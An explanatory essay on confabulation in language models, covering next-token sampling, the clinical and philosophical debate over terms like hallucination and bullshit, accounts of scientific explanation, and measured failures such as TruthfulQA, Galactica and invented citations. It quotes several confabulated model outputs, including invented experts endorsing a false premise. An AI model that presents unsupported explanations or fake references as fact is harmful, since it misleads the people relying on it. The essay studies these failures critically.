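# Confabulation in language models and the true explanations that science needs

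## What is confabulation in a language model?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Sometimes it writes a fluent, unhedged statement that nothing available to it supports, which is called a confabulation. Most confabulations are false, though some turn out true by luck. The public mostly knows the problem as "hallucination", from stories about chatbots that invented court cases and journal articles. Confabulation is most troublesome in answers to "why" questions, because anyone can look up a made-up date, but a made-up reason can use the right technical words in the right order and still be unsupported.

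### How GPT-3 writes an answer

GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, is now outdated, but it uses the basic procedure with few additions. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes the model, which has 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in 96 layers of computation.

Text enters the model as tokens. A token is a word or a fragment of a word, and the program handles each one as a number. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 of them at a time. Its layers turn every token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and a mechanism called self-attention adjusts each vector according to the tokens that come before it. At the end stands a score for every token that could come next, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

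p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is a setting called temperature. Lowering the temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and raising it spreads the probability out. The program then samples a token, meaning it draws one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. Pantsar and Fabry (2024) explain in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* that ChatGPT does not always take the most probable token, because some randomness better imitates the variety of human writing.

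The scores come from pretraining. The training program takes a passage from a large corpus, has the model assign probabilities to the next token, and then adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. The loss for each token is −log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), where x_t is the token in the corpus and x_1, …, x_{t−1} are the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. OpenAI pretrained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). The formula is the same for a sentence from a careful textbook and one from a confused forum post, and some theorists hold that the statistics of the task would produce a certain rate of error regardless.

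A language model learns a great deal of true information by predicting text. Without consulting any document, GPT-3 correctly answered 64.3% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, with no worked examples in the prompt and 71.2% with a batch of them. Brown and colleagues also found in 2020 that people had difficulty telling its news articles from human ones, even though it got roughly a third of the trivia questions wrong.

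Suppose a biochemist types a "why" question: "Why did the protein sample turn cloudy overnight?" (The example and its numbers are invented.) The program converts the question into tokens, and the model starts its reply with "The sample turned cloudy because". The next word might be "protein" with a probability of 40%, "bacteria" with 15%, "salt" with 10%, or one of many less likely words. The model draws "protein", which becomes part of the text, so the next calculation favours words that go well with it. A dozen draws later the answer reads: "The sample turned cloudy because protein came out of solution as the tube cooled." If the model had drawn "bacteria" instead, the biochemist would have read, with no more hesitation in the wording, that bacteria had grown in the buffer.

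None of the steps involves the tube. The program converts words to tokens using a lookup table. The scores depend on the question and on parameters fixed in training, before the sample existed. Sampling uses a random number. The 40% reflects how words about cloudy samples go together in text, which may well make it a decent guess about cloudy samples in general, but the sentence reads as a report on this one. If the sampling temperature were turned down until the program always took the top token, it would produce "protein" every time, still without any information from the tube. The answer may be right, since protein does come out of solution in the cold, but the biochemist can't conclude that from the sentence.

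GPT-3, as Brown and colleagues tested it, had only been pretrained. ChatGPT and its successors also go through post-training, which moves the model towards answers that people prefer or that a developer can mark as correct. In the common version, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the training program shifts the language model towards answers that the second model rates highly. Pantsar and Fabry write that developers want coherent language, accurate answers and nothing harmful. People do therefore compare some of the model's output with the facts, but they do so during training, on the training questions. When the post-trained model receives the biochemist's question, it still predicts one token at a time, only with different parameters. It may now be more likely to write that it cannot tell without more information, which is a real improvement,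 but it produces that answer by predicting tokens too. A system that fetches documents or runs a program before it answers has more to go on than a plain model, which has only its parameters and the prompt.

### Patients, and people in general

Neuropsychologists used the word "confabulation" before it was applied to language models. A patient with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder that usually follows years of heavy drinking and a lack of thiamine, may say he spent the day at the office when he has been on a hospital ward for weeks. He believes what he says and doesn't intend to deceive anyone. In a 1987 study of patients with Korsakoff's and Alzheimer's disease, Michael Kopelman distinguished spontaneous confabulation, which is confident, elaborate and internally coherent, from provoked confabulation, a briefer wrong answer to a direct question.

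*The Character of Confabulation*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, turns Kopelman's distinction into three measurements for language models. It measures confidence of delivery by entropy, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one token and high when it spreads it over many. It uses an elaboration ratio as a proxy for storytelling, and the gap between the confidence a model reports and its actual confidence as a sign of failed self-monitoring. The paper applies these measures to 200 answers that a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, gave to TriviaQA questions with its step-by-step reasoning switched on or off. The resulting categories agreed fairly well with hand labels for 50 answers (a kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

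With reasoning off, the model refused 69% of the questions and got 3% right. With reasoning on, it attempted every question, got 17% right and confabulated on 66% (29% spontaneous, 37% provoked). A benchmark that reports only accuracy would show an improvement but not the change from refusing to inventing answers. The percentages come from one very small model, so they may not hold for others. The clinical labels also change meaning slightly here. Every TriviaQA item is a direct question, so "spontaneous" describes the manner of an answer and can't mean that the answer was unprompted.

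People can confabulate without brain damage. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that healthy people invent reasons for their own choices. Shoppers who chose among identical pairs of stockings favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. Pantsar and Fabry write that researchers have also found confabulation in other groups, including young children and hypnotised adults.

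Human confabulations can closely resemble a language model's output. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) collects them by asking people questions they can't answer. One reply about the Roth IRA, an American retirement account, invents a flat 15% tax on withdrawals and compulsory payouts from the age of 65, all in the language of financial regulation. Another says the database command GROUP BY splits a query into parallel parts, when it actually gathers rows together. Like a correct explanation, this reply names the command and describes its mechanism and use. These people had learned how such answers sound without learning the answers themselves, and a text predictor can easily be in the same position. The process that produces the confabulation isn't necessarily the same in both.

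### Hallucination, confabulation, fabrication, bullshit

Each of the words in circulation brings along a theory of what went wrong, and Pantsar and Fabry think that the theories do harm.

In psychology, a "hallucination" is roughly a perceptual experience without a stimulus to cause it. There is no evidence that a chatbot has perceptual experiences, and Pantsar and Fabry add that writing a sentence is an action, so even as a metaphor the word describes the wrong kind of process. Anyone who took it seriously would look for a fault in the system's input. In the biochemist's case, the input was fine but didn't contain the answer.

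The term "confabulation" describes the error as a fault of memory. The journalist Benj Edwards argued for it in 2023, saying that a gap-filling principle is at work in ChatGPT. Pantsar and Fabry object that clinicians and philosophers disagree about what the word means, that memory confabulation concerns a person's own past, which a chatbot doesn't have, and that people confabulate largely to make sense of themselves to others. Stating a definition answers the first objection. The other two are good objections to the claim that people and chatbots share a mechanism. The term is also misleading because filling a "gap" suggests that the system normally remembers and only occasionally makes things up, whereas the same loop produces both the true and the false answer about the cloudy sample.

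*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) uses "fabrication" for wholly invented content, alongside plain factual errors. The word sounds more neutral, but in ordinary English a person who fabricates evidence does so knowingly. It also fits badly when a model repeats a mistake that people made first. The taxonomy's examples of incorrect facts include the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from space, which people have repeated for decades.

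The remaining term is "bullshit", which Pantsar and Fabry examine at length. The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater proposed it in 2024, using the word in Harry Frankfurt's sense. A bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. They call it hard bullshit when the speaker intends to mislead the audience about what he is up to, and soft bullshit when he doesn't. They hold that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind. For the hard kind, they rely on Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of predicting a system's behaviour as if it had beliefs and desires. Pantsar and Fabry reply that even soft bullshit presupposes a speaker with an agenda, and that a program doesn't have intentions just because we can ascribe them to it.

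The proposal has the clear merit of covering true outputs as well as false ones, because indifference to truth is a feature of how the text was produced. It seems about right for a model that has only been pretrained, if the indifference is attributed to the procedure and not to a speaker. It fits less well after post-training, where developers do select for accuracy, though imperfectly.

Pantsar and Fabry would drop the mental vocabulary and say "inaccurate" or "wrong". Those words suit a false date, but they don't cover an answer that is correct and unsupported, such as the one about the cloudy sample if protein really had come out of solution. This case comes up all the time with explanations. Here, "confabulation" therefore means a fluent, unhedged statement that nothing available to the system supports, whether in the training text, the prompt, or any documents or results the system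 has fetched. The term implies nothing about memory, belief or motive. Confabulations are usually false, but they don't have to be. One definition of confabulated memories in humans, quoted by Pantsar and Fabry, likewise allows a memory to match a real event so long as the match is a coincidence.

Some papers define confabulation more narrowly. *ReFACT* (2025), a test of whether systems can spot confabulation in scientific text, counts only fluent, plausible content that contains a factual error. Its example is the statement that mitochondria produce glucose through cellular respiration, when respiration actually breaks glucose down. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) is stricter and uses the word only for a wrong output that persists no matter what anyone changes at the time of answering. A figure for "confabulation" from either paper therefore leaves out made-up answers that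 happen to be correct.

### The case for confabulation

A few researchers think the usual attitude to confabulation is too hostile. In *Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) argue that confabulated text resembles human storytelling, that people use stories to make sense of things and to communicate, and that trying to eliminate confabulation could also remove a useful capacity. They trained a classifier on Reddit posts to distinguish stories from other writing, and used the probability it assigned to "story" as a measure of narrativity. They then applied it to three collections of dialogue in which earlier researchers had marked the hallucinated replies.

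| Collection | Mean narrativity, hallucinated replies | Mean narrativity, replies counted as true |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | 0.620 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | 0.658 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | 0.655 | 0.638 |

The difference runs in the same direction each time, but the evidence about language models is weaker than it looks in the table. People wrote the FaithDial replies, and BEGIN mixes human replies with those of older models. ChatGPT wrote all the hallucinated replies in HaluEval, but that dataset has by far the smallest gap, and the top quarter of its true replies begins at a slightly higher score than the top quarter of its hallucinated ones (0.768 against 0.759). The "true" group in FaithDial includes every reply without a hallucination label, even generic and uncooperative ones. A bland reply that makes no definite claim is unlikely to read like a story, so these replies might account for part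 of the difference.

Sui and colleagues claim more about coherence than they measured. In their abstract, they describe hallucinated outputs as more coherent than true ones. To support this, they related coherence to narrativity (how story-like a reply is) across all replies, but they did not directly compare the coherence of true and false replies. The association is statistically significant in a sample of 65,287, but its pseudo-R² is 0.004, so knowing a reply's narrativity barely helps predict its coherence.

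If the pattern does hold up, its value would lie in sense-making and communication. Stories keep a conversation coherent, persuade better than structured arguments, and help patients reorder their experience after an illness. Sui and colleagues take these benefits from research on human storytelling, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether people benefit from confabulated replies in particular. They also mention protein design and creative writing as areas where invention is welcome.

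None of this applies to stating facts. The theory of narrative that they rely on judges a story by whether its parts agree with one another and whether it fits what the listener already believes, and a false explanation can do well on both counts. If stories are more persuasive, a false explanation told as a story does more damage than a clumsy one. In protein design, an invented molecule is a candidate that somebody still has to make to see whether it folds. "Protein came out of solution as the tube cooled" could be useful to the biochemist in the same way, as a suggestion to test by warming the tube to see whether it clears, but the model presented it as the reason.

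## What makes an explanation good enough for science?

The model's answer about the cloudy sample included a cause, possibly the right one. Whether that makes it an explanation depends on what an explanation has to do, which philosophers of science have argued about since the 1940s. Their accounts are easiest to compare on a question with a known answer, such as why summer is warmer than winter.

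Astronomers explain the seasons by the tilt of Earth's axis, which is 23.5 degrees according to Cococubed's lecture text *Reason For The Season*. The axis points in the same direction while Earth circles the sun, so each hemisphere leans towards the sun for half the year and away from it for the other half. According to *The Cause of the Seasons* (Frye, 2016), the prevailing idea among the public is that Earth is closer to the sun in summer. The ancient Greeks explained the seasons with a myth in which Hades, god of the underworld, kidnaps Persephone and releases her on condition that she comes back to him every year. Each time she goes back, her mother Demeter, goddess of the earth, grieves and makes the world cold.

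### Laws and true premises

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, treated an explanation as an argument. Its conclusion describes the thing to be explained, and its premises state general laws and the particular conditions that held at the time. They set four requirements. The conclusion must follow logically from the premises, and the premises must include laws that the derivation uses, be testable at least in principle, and be true.

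Hempel and Oppenheim's first example is a thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops for a moment and then climbs. The heat reaches the glass tube first, so the tube expands and leaves the mercury more room. Then the mercury warms up, and it expands more than glass does. Anyone who knew the laws of expansion and how the thermometer was made could have predicted both the drop and the rise. They hold that every complete explanation could have served as a prediction. By that standard, "the car turned over because a tyre burst" is incomplete, and so is the answer about the cloudy sample. That answer gives neither the concentration of the protein nor the temperature at which it stops dissolving, so nobody could have predicted the cloudiness from it.

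The axial tilt is a good explanation by this standard. When the sun is lower, a beam of sunlight spreads over more ground, and the light on each square metre is proportional to the sine of the sun's angle above the horizon. At 40 degrees north, roughly the latitude of Madrid, the noon sun is 90 − 40 + 23.5 = 73.5 degrees above the horizon in late June and 90 − 40 − 23.5 = 26.5 degrees in late December. The sines are 0.96 and 0.45, so, ignoring the atmosphere, level ground in Madrid gets less than half as much noon sunlight in December as in June. The days are also shorter in December.

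The distance theory also uses a true law, since a planet does receive more sunlight when it is closer to the sun. But its premise that Earth is closest to the sun during Madrid's summer is false. Earth is closest in January and farthest away in July, as the Perimeter Institute's *PI kids are asking* explains. If someone adds to the myth the law that the world turns cold whenever Demeter grieves, the myth arguably meets the first three requirements, and only the requirement of truth excludes it.

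Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring that an explanation be strongly supported by evidence rather than true. They rejected the idea because an explanation that was well supported in one period and refuted in the next would have been correct at first and then stopped being correct. It seems more sensible to say that it was never correct, although people once had good reason to believe it.

### What would change if something else did

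True premises and a valid derivation aren't enough for an explanation, because the Madrid calculation also works in reverse. The noon sun's height over Madrid differs by 47 degrees between June and December, and an astronomer can halve that to deduce the Earth's tilt of 23.5 degrees. But the sun's height doesn't explain why the Earth is tilted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, on most theories of explanation a set of claims can be true, accurate and well supported and still explain nothing.

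Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, argues that an explanation tells us how one thing would change if somebody manipulated another. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, summarises the view by saying that causal information explains because it answers "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions.

In Woodward's barometer example, changes in air pressure cause both storms and the barometer's readings, so the readings predict storms very well. To find out whether the readings also cause storms, an experimenter could choose readings with a random number generator and nail the dial in place at each one. The correlation between readings and storms would then disappear. Woodward calls this kind of manipulation an intervention. It must change the factor under study, affect the outcome only through that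 factor, if at all, and be uncorrelated with other causes of the outcome. A drug trial fails the third condition if the healthier patients get the drug, and the second if patients recover because knowing that they are getting it makes them hopeful. The definition uses causal words, as Woodward admits, so it can't reduce causation to anything simpler. He denies that it is viciously circular, because it doesn't presuppose the causal link that the experimenter is testing.

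Woodward requires only that an explanation correctly describe what would happen if something were changed, even if nobody can make the change, as with straightening the Earth's axis. With an upright axis, Madrid's noon sun would stand at 50 degrees all year and the seasons would almost vanish. With the present tilt and a circular orbit, hardly anything would change, since the distance to the sun now varies by only about 3% and the total sunlight by about 7%. The distance theory is wrong about both cases. From the myth we can only work out what would happen if Demeter's situation changed, for instance that spring would come early if somebody consoled her.

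The decisive observation, which is close to an experiment, compares Madrid and Sydney in January. The two cities are practically the same distance from the sun, but Madrid leans away from it and is cold, while Sydney leans towards it and is hot. The hemispheres also have different amounts of land and ocean, but that couldn't turn winter into summer. Someone in Sydney who never heard from the north could have kept the distance theory for life, since Earth is closest to the sun in the Australian summer. Frye refutes the theory with a phone call from Arizona to a friend in Sydney.

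### How it could work and how it does work

A drug trial may show that a drug cures people without showing how. Philosophers who study mechanisms want an explanation to include the steps between taking the drug and recovering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) describes a mechanism as an organised system of parts that together produce an effect. Carl Craver, one of these philosophers, calls an account with relevant pieces missing a "mechanism sketch". He includes even the Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse, which gave a role to channels opening and closing in the cell membrane but did not identify the molecular machinery that opens them. His critics reply that leaving out detail often does no harm and sometimes improves an explanation.

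A detailed explanation can still describe the wrong mechanism. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, distinguish "how-possibly" explanations, which show how something could come about, from "how-actually" explanations, which identify what did bring it about. One of their examples is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Two kinds of counter sit on a grid, and a counter moves if fewer than, say, a third of its neighbours are of its own kind. The board ends up segregated. This undermines the belief that segregation requires strong prejudice, but it doesn't explain how any actual city became segregated.

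Distance from the sun is a how-possibly explanation of the seasons. A planet with an upright axis and a long, narrow orbit would have summers and winters, each covering the whole planet at once, but Earth isn't such a planet. Many confabulated explanations are probably of this kind. A model could correctly describe, in molecular detail, how protein comes out of solution in the cold, and the biochemist would be no closer to knowing whether that happened in her tube.

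### Explanations that are hard to vary

The distance theory is false, but it is still better thinking than the myth. The physicist David Deutsch tries to explain why in his 2009 TED talk, *A new way to explain explanation*. Testability, the usual answer, can't be the reason, because the myth is testable too. If Demeter's grief causes winter, winter should come everywhere at once. Someone who announces with no good reason that the sun will go out next Tuesday has also made a testable prediction.

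Deutsch objects that the myth's details are easy to change. Persephone might have escaped from Hades and come back every spring for revenge, cooling the underworld and venting its heat to the surface. The seasons would be the same. Habaraduwa (2024), in *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations*, adds that any other god would serve equally well. If the Greeks had learned about Australia, Deutsch says, they could have decided that Demeter drives the heat away into the other hemisphere. The myth would then have correctly predicted opposite seasons without being a better explanation. The tilt explanation can't be adjusted like that, because no easy change would make it predict the same season in both hemispheres. Evidence unrelated to seasons also supports its parts. For example, physicists know that a spinning sphere in space keeps its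 axis pointing in a constant direction.

In an online thread about the talk, titled *David Deutsch*, one commenter objected that "hard to vary" only means free of unnecessary detail. Another replied that "Everyone just acts in his own interest" has no unnecessary detail, yet people can stretch it to fit any behaviour. The reply seems right. A bigger difficulty is that Deutsch gives no measure of how hard to vary an explanation is, and the distance theory passes his test rather well. Every part of it is needed, and its defenders couldn't easily adjust it to fit the weather in Sydney. So scientists can use the criterion to choose which explanations to test, but they still need the tests to rule out the false ones.

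### Lovely explanations and likely ones

Usually several explanations are available, and one way to choose among them is what philosophers call "inference to the best explanation". Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, trace it to Charles Peirce, who used "abduction" for reasoning from an effect to a supposed cause, and to Gilbert Harman, who in 1965 described choosing the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence if it were true. The inference can fail. For example, footprints by the window and a missing laptop suggest a burglar, but the owner may later learn that a friend borrowed the laptop.

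The philosopher Peter Lipton distinguished two senses in which an explanation can be "best". A lovely explanation would give a lot of understanding if it were true, and a likely explanation is probably true. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) describes lovely explanations as elegant, unifying and simple. The distance theory is lovely because anyone who has moved closer to a fire understands it at once.

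Bayes' theorem shows how it stops being likely:

P(h | e) ∝ P(e | h) × P(h)

The probability of a hypothesis after some evidence is proportional to its probability beforehand multiplied by how probable it made that evidence. In an example with invented numbers, someone gives the distance theory a probability of 70% and the tilt 30%, then hears that Sydney is hot in January. The tilt makes this report 99% probable. The distance theory makes it 1% probable, since the report could be mistaken. Multiplying gives 0.007 for distance and 0.297 for tilt, so the distance theory falls to about 2%. The patched myth also fits the report perfectly, but it gains little, because the myths' initial probability must be divided among countless versions that predict different things. Some philosophers regard inference to the best explanation as an informal version of this calculation. Others, notably Igor Douven,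 think a good explanation should get more probability than the formula gives it.

In some of Chacón Sartori's experiments, a model acted successfully but misidentified the reason. Chacón Sartori argues that training pushes language models towards the lovely explanation because it rewards text that people find compelling. This describes post-training on people's preferences better than pretraining, and even in post-training developers also reward correct answers. The danger of favouring lovely explanations is clearer in a method that judges an explanation from its text alone.

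*Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes four such criteria. An explanation is consistent if its statements, together with the premise of the question, logically entail the conclusion. It is parsimonious if the proof is short and introduces few new concepts. It is coherent if its steps support one another. The fourth criterion is how certain the wording sounds. "Summer is warm because Earth is closer to the sun" would probably score well on all four. The consistency criterion is close to Hempel and Oppenheim's first requirement, but none of the four corresponds to their last, that the explanatory statements be true.

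### Does a model infer, or does it only look that way?

Floridi and colleagues argue that a model's output resembles inference to the best explanation but isn't the same thing. In their example, a user asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. The chatbot suggests a weak battery and thickened oil, then concludes that "based on your description" the battery is the most likely cause, although the user has described only the cold. They see this conclusion as a conversational move that the model picked up from human explanations. The model produces candidate explanations but has no feedback from the world to judge them by, and it tends to offer an explanation even when none is justified, which they call "over-abduction".

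*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) takes a more favorable view of models' abilities. It distinguishes weak abduction, coming up with plausible hypotheses, from strong abduction, selecting the most plausible one, and says models can do both when the prompt contains the material they need. Floridi and colleagues don't dispute the performance. They mention near-human results on a test of choosing the best explanation of a story, but attribute them to patterns in the training text.

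Two recent papers suggest that language models don't yet perform very well on abductive tasks. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026) is a survey that treats proposing and selecting explanations as separate tasks and tests a range of models on standard benchmarks. It concludes that abduction in language models is still at an early stage. In *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026), models did worse on abductive problems than on deductive ones. Low scores can't settle the dispute, though, because people can also reason and get poor results.

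Part of the disagreement is about the word "inference". The fact that a model works by statistics is a weak reason to deny that it infers anything. Floridi and colleagues themselves write that a Bayesian network, a program that computes the most probable cause of a patient's symptoms, effectively performs inference to the best explanation. Their point that a chatbot can't check its explanations is much stronger. If the user added that the headlights were bright and the chatbot switched from blaming the battery to blaming the oil, it would be doing some of what the inference requires, but it still couldn't look at the headlights itself. Whatever the process is called, a scientist who uses such an answer has to get it checked some other way. Floridi and colleagues recommend that the model propose hypotheses and people test them.

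### False models that explain

Taken literally, Hempel and Oppenheim's requirement that explanations be true would rule out many explanations in physics. Textbooks explain how a block slides by assuming a frictionless plane, which doesn't exist. The philosophers Catherine Elgin and Angela Potochnik have both argued that such idealisations are more than temporary flaws. Scientists keep them despite knowing they are false, and understand the world better with their help. If physics can explain with falsehoods, it may seem unfair to require a chatbot's explanations to be true.

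The best reply is that an idealised model must still be right about the factors that matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Michael Strevens holds that an explanation should contain only the influences that made a difference to the event. When a rock breaks a window, many physical details affect how the glass shatters, but most don't affect whether it shatters. A false statement about one of those irrelevant details doesn't undermine the explanation of why the window broke.

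A block on a frictionless slope of angle θ accelerates at g sin θ, where g is the acceleration of free fall. With friction, a sliding block accelerates at g(sin θ − μ cos θ), where μ measures how strongly the surfaces grip. On a very slippery 30-degree slope, with μ at 0.02, the frictionless formula gives an answer only about 4% too high. With μ at 0.6, the block never starts to slide. The frictionless model therefore explains what happens on ice but not on sandpaper, and a physicist can work out how much friction there must be before the explanation fails.

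The explanation of the seasons is also idealised. The Madrid calculation treated the Earth as a perfect sphere without air and ignored the slightly oval orbit. Correcting these simplifications would not remove summer, but setting the tilt to zero would. Whether a simplification is acceptable also depends on the question. A circular orbit is accurate enough to explain why there are summers, but it can't explain why sunlight at the top of the atmosphere is a little stronger in the southern summer than in the northern one.

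Some idealisations are harder to defend this way. Physicists derive a perfectly sharp boiling point by treating a liquid as infinitely many particles. If they use the true, finite number, the boiling point they derive is no longer perfectly sharp. The false assumption therefore seems to be part of the explanation. Philosophers still disagree about how to interpret this, but it doesn't justify an explanation that names the wrong cause.

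### Four tests

A lucky guess could satisfy every one of these accounts. With the concentration and the temperature filled in, the model's answer about the cloudy tube could be true, name the actual mechanism and correctly predict the effect of warming, and the biochemist would still have no reason to believe it until she tested it or found out what it rested on. An explanation that is good enough for science should therefore pass four tests:

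- It is true where it matters. It may simplify, but the answer has to survive when someone replaces the simplifications with the facts.
- It says what an intervention would do. A reader can work out from it what would happen if somebody changed the supposed cause and left everything else alone.
- Its details are constrained. If its author could swap one detail for another and still account for the same observations, that detail explains nothing.
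- Its evidence can be traced. A reader can follow each important claim back to an observation, an experiment or a document that could have shown it to be wrong.

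## How have language models fared as explainers of science since GPT-3?

GPT-3 often failed much simpler tests than these. In August 2020, about three months after OpenAI described the model, Marcus and Davis published *GPT-3, Bloviator*, which included short stories they had given it to continue. In one of them, you pour yourself a glass of cranberry juice and absent-mindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. It looks all right, you have a cold and can't smell it, and you are very thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead," although nothing in the drink was poisonous.

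Marcus and Davis argued that the model wrote this because similar words often follow such sentences in text, and that it had worked out nothing about juice. They are probably right on the second point. But GPT-3 at that time continued whatever text it was given, and a story that mentions a suspicious drink and a blocked nose does read like the start of a poisoning. The sample was also small. OpenAI hadn't given them access, so a colleague who had it ran the prompts for them.

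Defenders of GPT-3 replied that a better prompt would bring out the right answer. Marcus and Davis tried a prompt that explained that some mixtures are dangerous and others harmless, then offered two options. The model picked "safe", but random guessing would have done so half the time. They objected that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. This matters a great deal for explanations, because a person who asks why something happened usually doesn't know the answer, and so can't tell when the wording has produced a wrong one.

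### Permission to say "that is nonsense"

Some users thought GPT-3 gave silly answers because nobody had told it that it could object. One of their prompts told the model to reply "yo be real" to nonsensical questions and to answer the others. The prompt partly worked. A later version of GPT-3 replied "yo be real" when the user asked how a poppycock can reveal its inner confabulation, and it answered a sensible question by dating the telephone to 1876.

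But it gave the same reply when the user asked who President Warren Harding's great-grandparents were and how large a house the American writer Lysander Spooner grew up in. Both are sensible questions with definite answers. The model seemed to treat a question as nonsense whenever it lacked the answer.

The user then added a third option, "don't know". The model now gave that answer for Harding and Spooner, which was an improvement, and for the number of chromosomes in a ginkgo cell, where it had earlier answered 40 (the right number is 24). Asked whether African and Indonesian coelacanths, a rare kind of fish, can interbreed, the model answered "No" with the first prompt and "Yes" with the new one. When another user went back to the first prompt and had the program generate 20 candidate answers and keep the best, the model replied that there was no record of anybody trying. Only the instructions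 and the sampling had changed. These informal trials covered only a handful of questions, so they give no error rates, but they do show that a well-chosen prompt could recover information that a careless one missed, and that a "No" from GPT-3 could mean very little.

GPT-3 was just as fluent when users asked for reasons. On the humorous blog AI Weirdness, the blogger gave it three true facts in a know-it-all tone and let it add more. One addition was that flowers "bend light toward the color pink" to attract pollinators, and that if the pollinators' eyes were red, flowers would bend it toward red instead. This even has the form that Woodward asks for, since it includes a claim about what would happen if something else changed. The blogger had invited that tone and was looking for funny results. A less playful case came from InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had post-trained to follow instructions.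 In May 2022, Marcus reported in *Noam Chomsky and GPT-3* that somebody had asked it why eating socks after meditation is good. Its answer was that, according to some experts, a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. The question contained a false assumption, and the model supplied a mechanism and authorities to support it.

### Were larger models less truthful?

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) measured this kind of failure in *TruthfulQA*. They wrote 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories, and chose subjects on which many people believe something false. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis, a common belief without good evidence behind it. Human judges marked an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "I have no comment" counted as truthful. They separately marked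 whether an answer was informative.

People gave truthful answers to 94% of the questions. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged careful answers, was truthful on 58%. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones in the same family, although larger models had done better on most other tests.

Lin, Hilton and Evans attributed this to what they called imitative falsehoods. If people often write that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, a model that predicts text more accurately will write it more often too. As evidence, they changed a few words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and the larger models did better on those versions. The test's design also contributed to the result. More than half of the questions came from a set that the researchers had tried on the largest GPT-3, dropping many that it got right. Small models also gave vague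 or irrelevant answers more often, and such answers are hard to mark as false.

The finding has not held as a general rule about model size. DeepMind reported at the end of 2021 that the largest version of its Gopher model did better than the smaller ones on the multiple-choice form of the test. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that GPT-4 was only slightly better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, after pretraining but much better after post-training, which fits the original explanation fairly well.

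TruthfulQA itself also no longer works well as a test. Turner and Kurzeja (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a few simple rules could score about 80% on the multiple-choice version without using the questions, because the true options were worded differently from the false ones. Evans, Chua and Lin released a repaired version the same month. But its questions have been public since 2021, and a model can learn a published list of popular myths without getting better at explaining something new.

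### Galactica

If the trouble was false beliefs on the internet, a natural remedy was to train on better text. Meta tried this with Galactica, which it released on 15 November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) reports a training corpus of 106 billion tokens from more than 48 million papers, textbooks, lecture notes and reference works, along with protein sequences and chemical formulas. The corpus was much smaller than those used for general models, but it was carefully selected. The largest version of the model had 120 billion parameters.

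Meta advertised Galactica as a tool that could summarise the literature, solve mathematical problems, write encyclopedia articles and annotate molecules. Some results supported this claim. When asked for well-known equations, Galactica wrote 68.2% of them correctly, against 49.0% for GPT-3. The researchers had also marked the citations in the training text so that the model could learn to predict which paper a passage should cite.

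Users of the public demo soon found that it produced articles on the history of bears in space, in the same sober style as everything else, and attributed nonexistent papers to real researchers. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, asked it about subjects he knew and complained that the answers were wrong or biased but sounded authoritative. Meta withdrew the demo after three days, but researchers could still download the model.

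Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, complained that people had been misusing the Galactica demo for fun, and many had indeed set out to get embarrassing output. The page also carried a warning that language models can hallucinate. Nobody measured how often Galactica gave wrong answers to scientists' sincere questions. Still, the case counts against the idea that clean training text is enough to prevent confabulation. Scientific papers contain almost nothing about bears in space, but the model wrote about them anyway, in the style of a reference work. Training on good papers teaches a model to imitate their style, which makes a false paper harder to notice.

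### Invented references in print

Researchers have measured invented references better than any other failure of language models in science, because a cited paper either exists or it doesn't. False explanations are much harder to count, since someone who knows the subject has to check each one.

Rates of fabricated citations were high from the start. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, found that 51% of the 732 citations across six earlier studies were fake. They then had ChatGPT write short literature reviews on 42 topics. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) recounts that GPT-3.5 invented 55% of the citations and GPT-4 invented 18%. The fake citations always named real journals.

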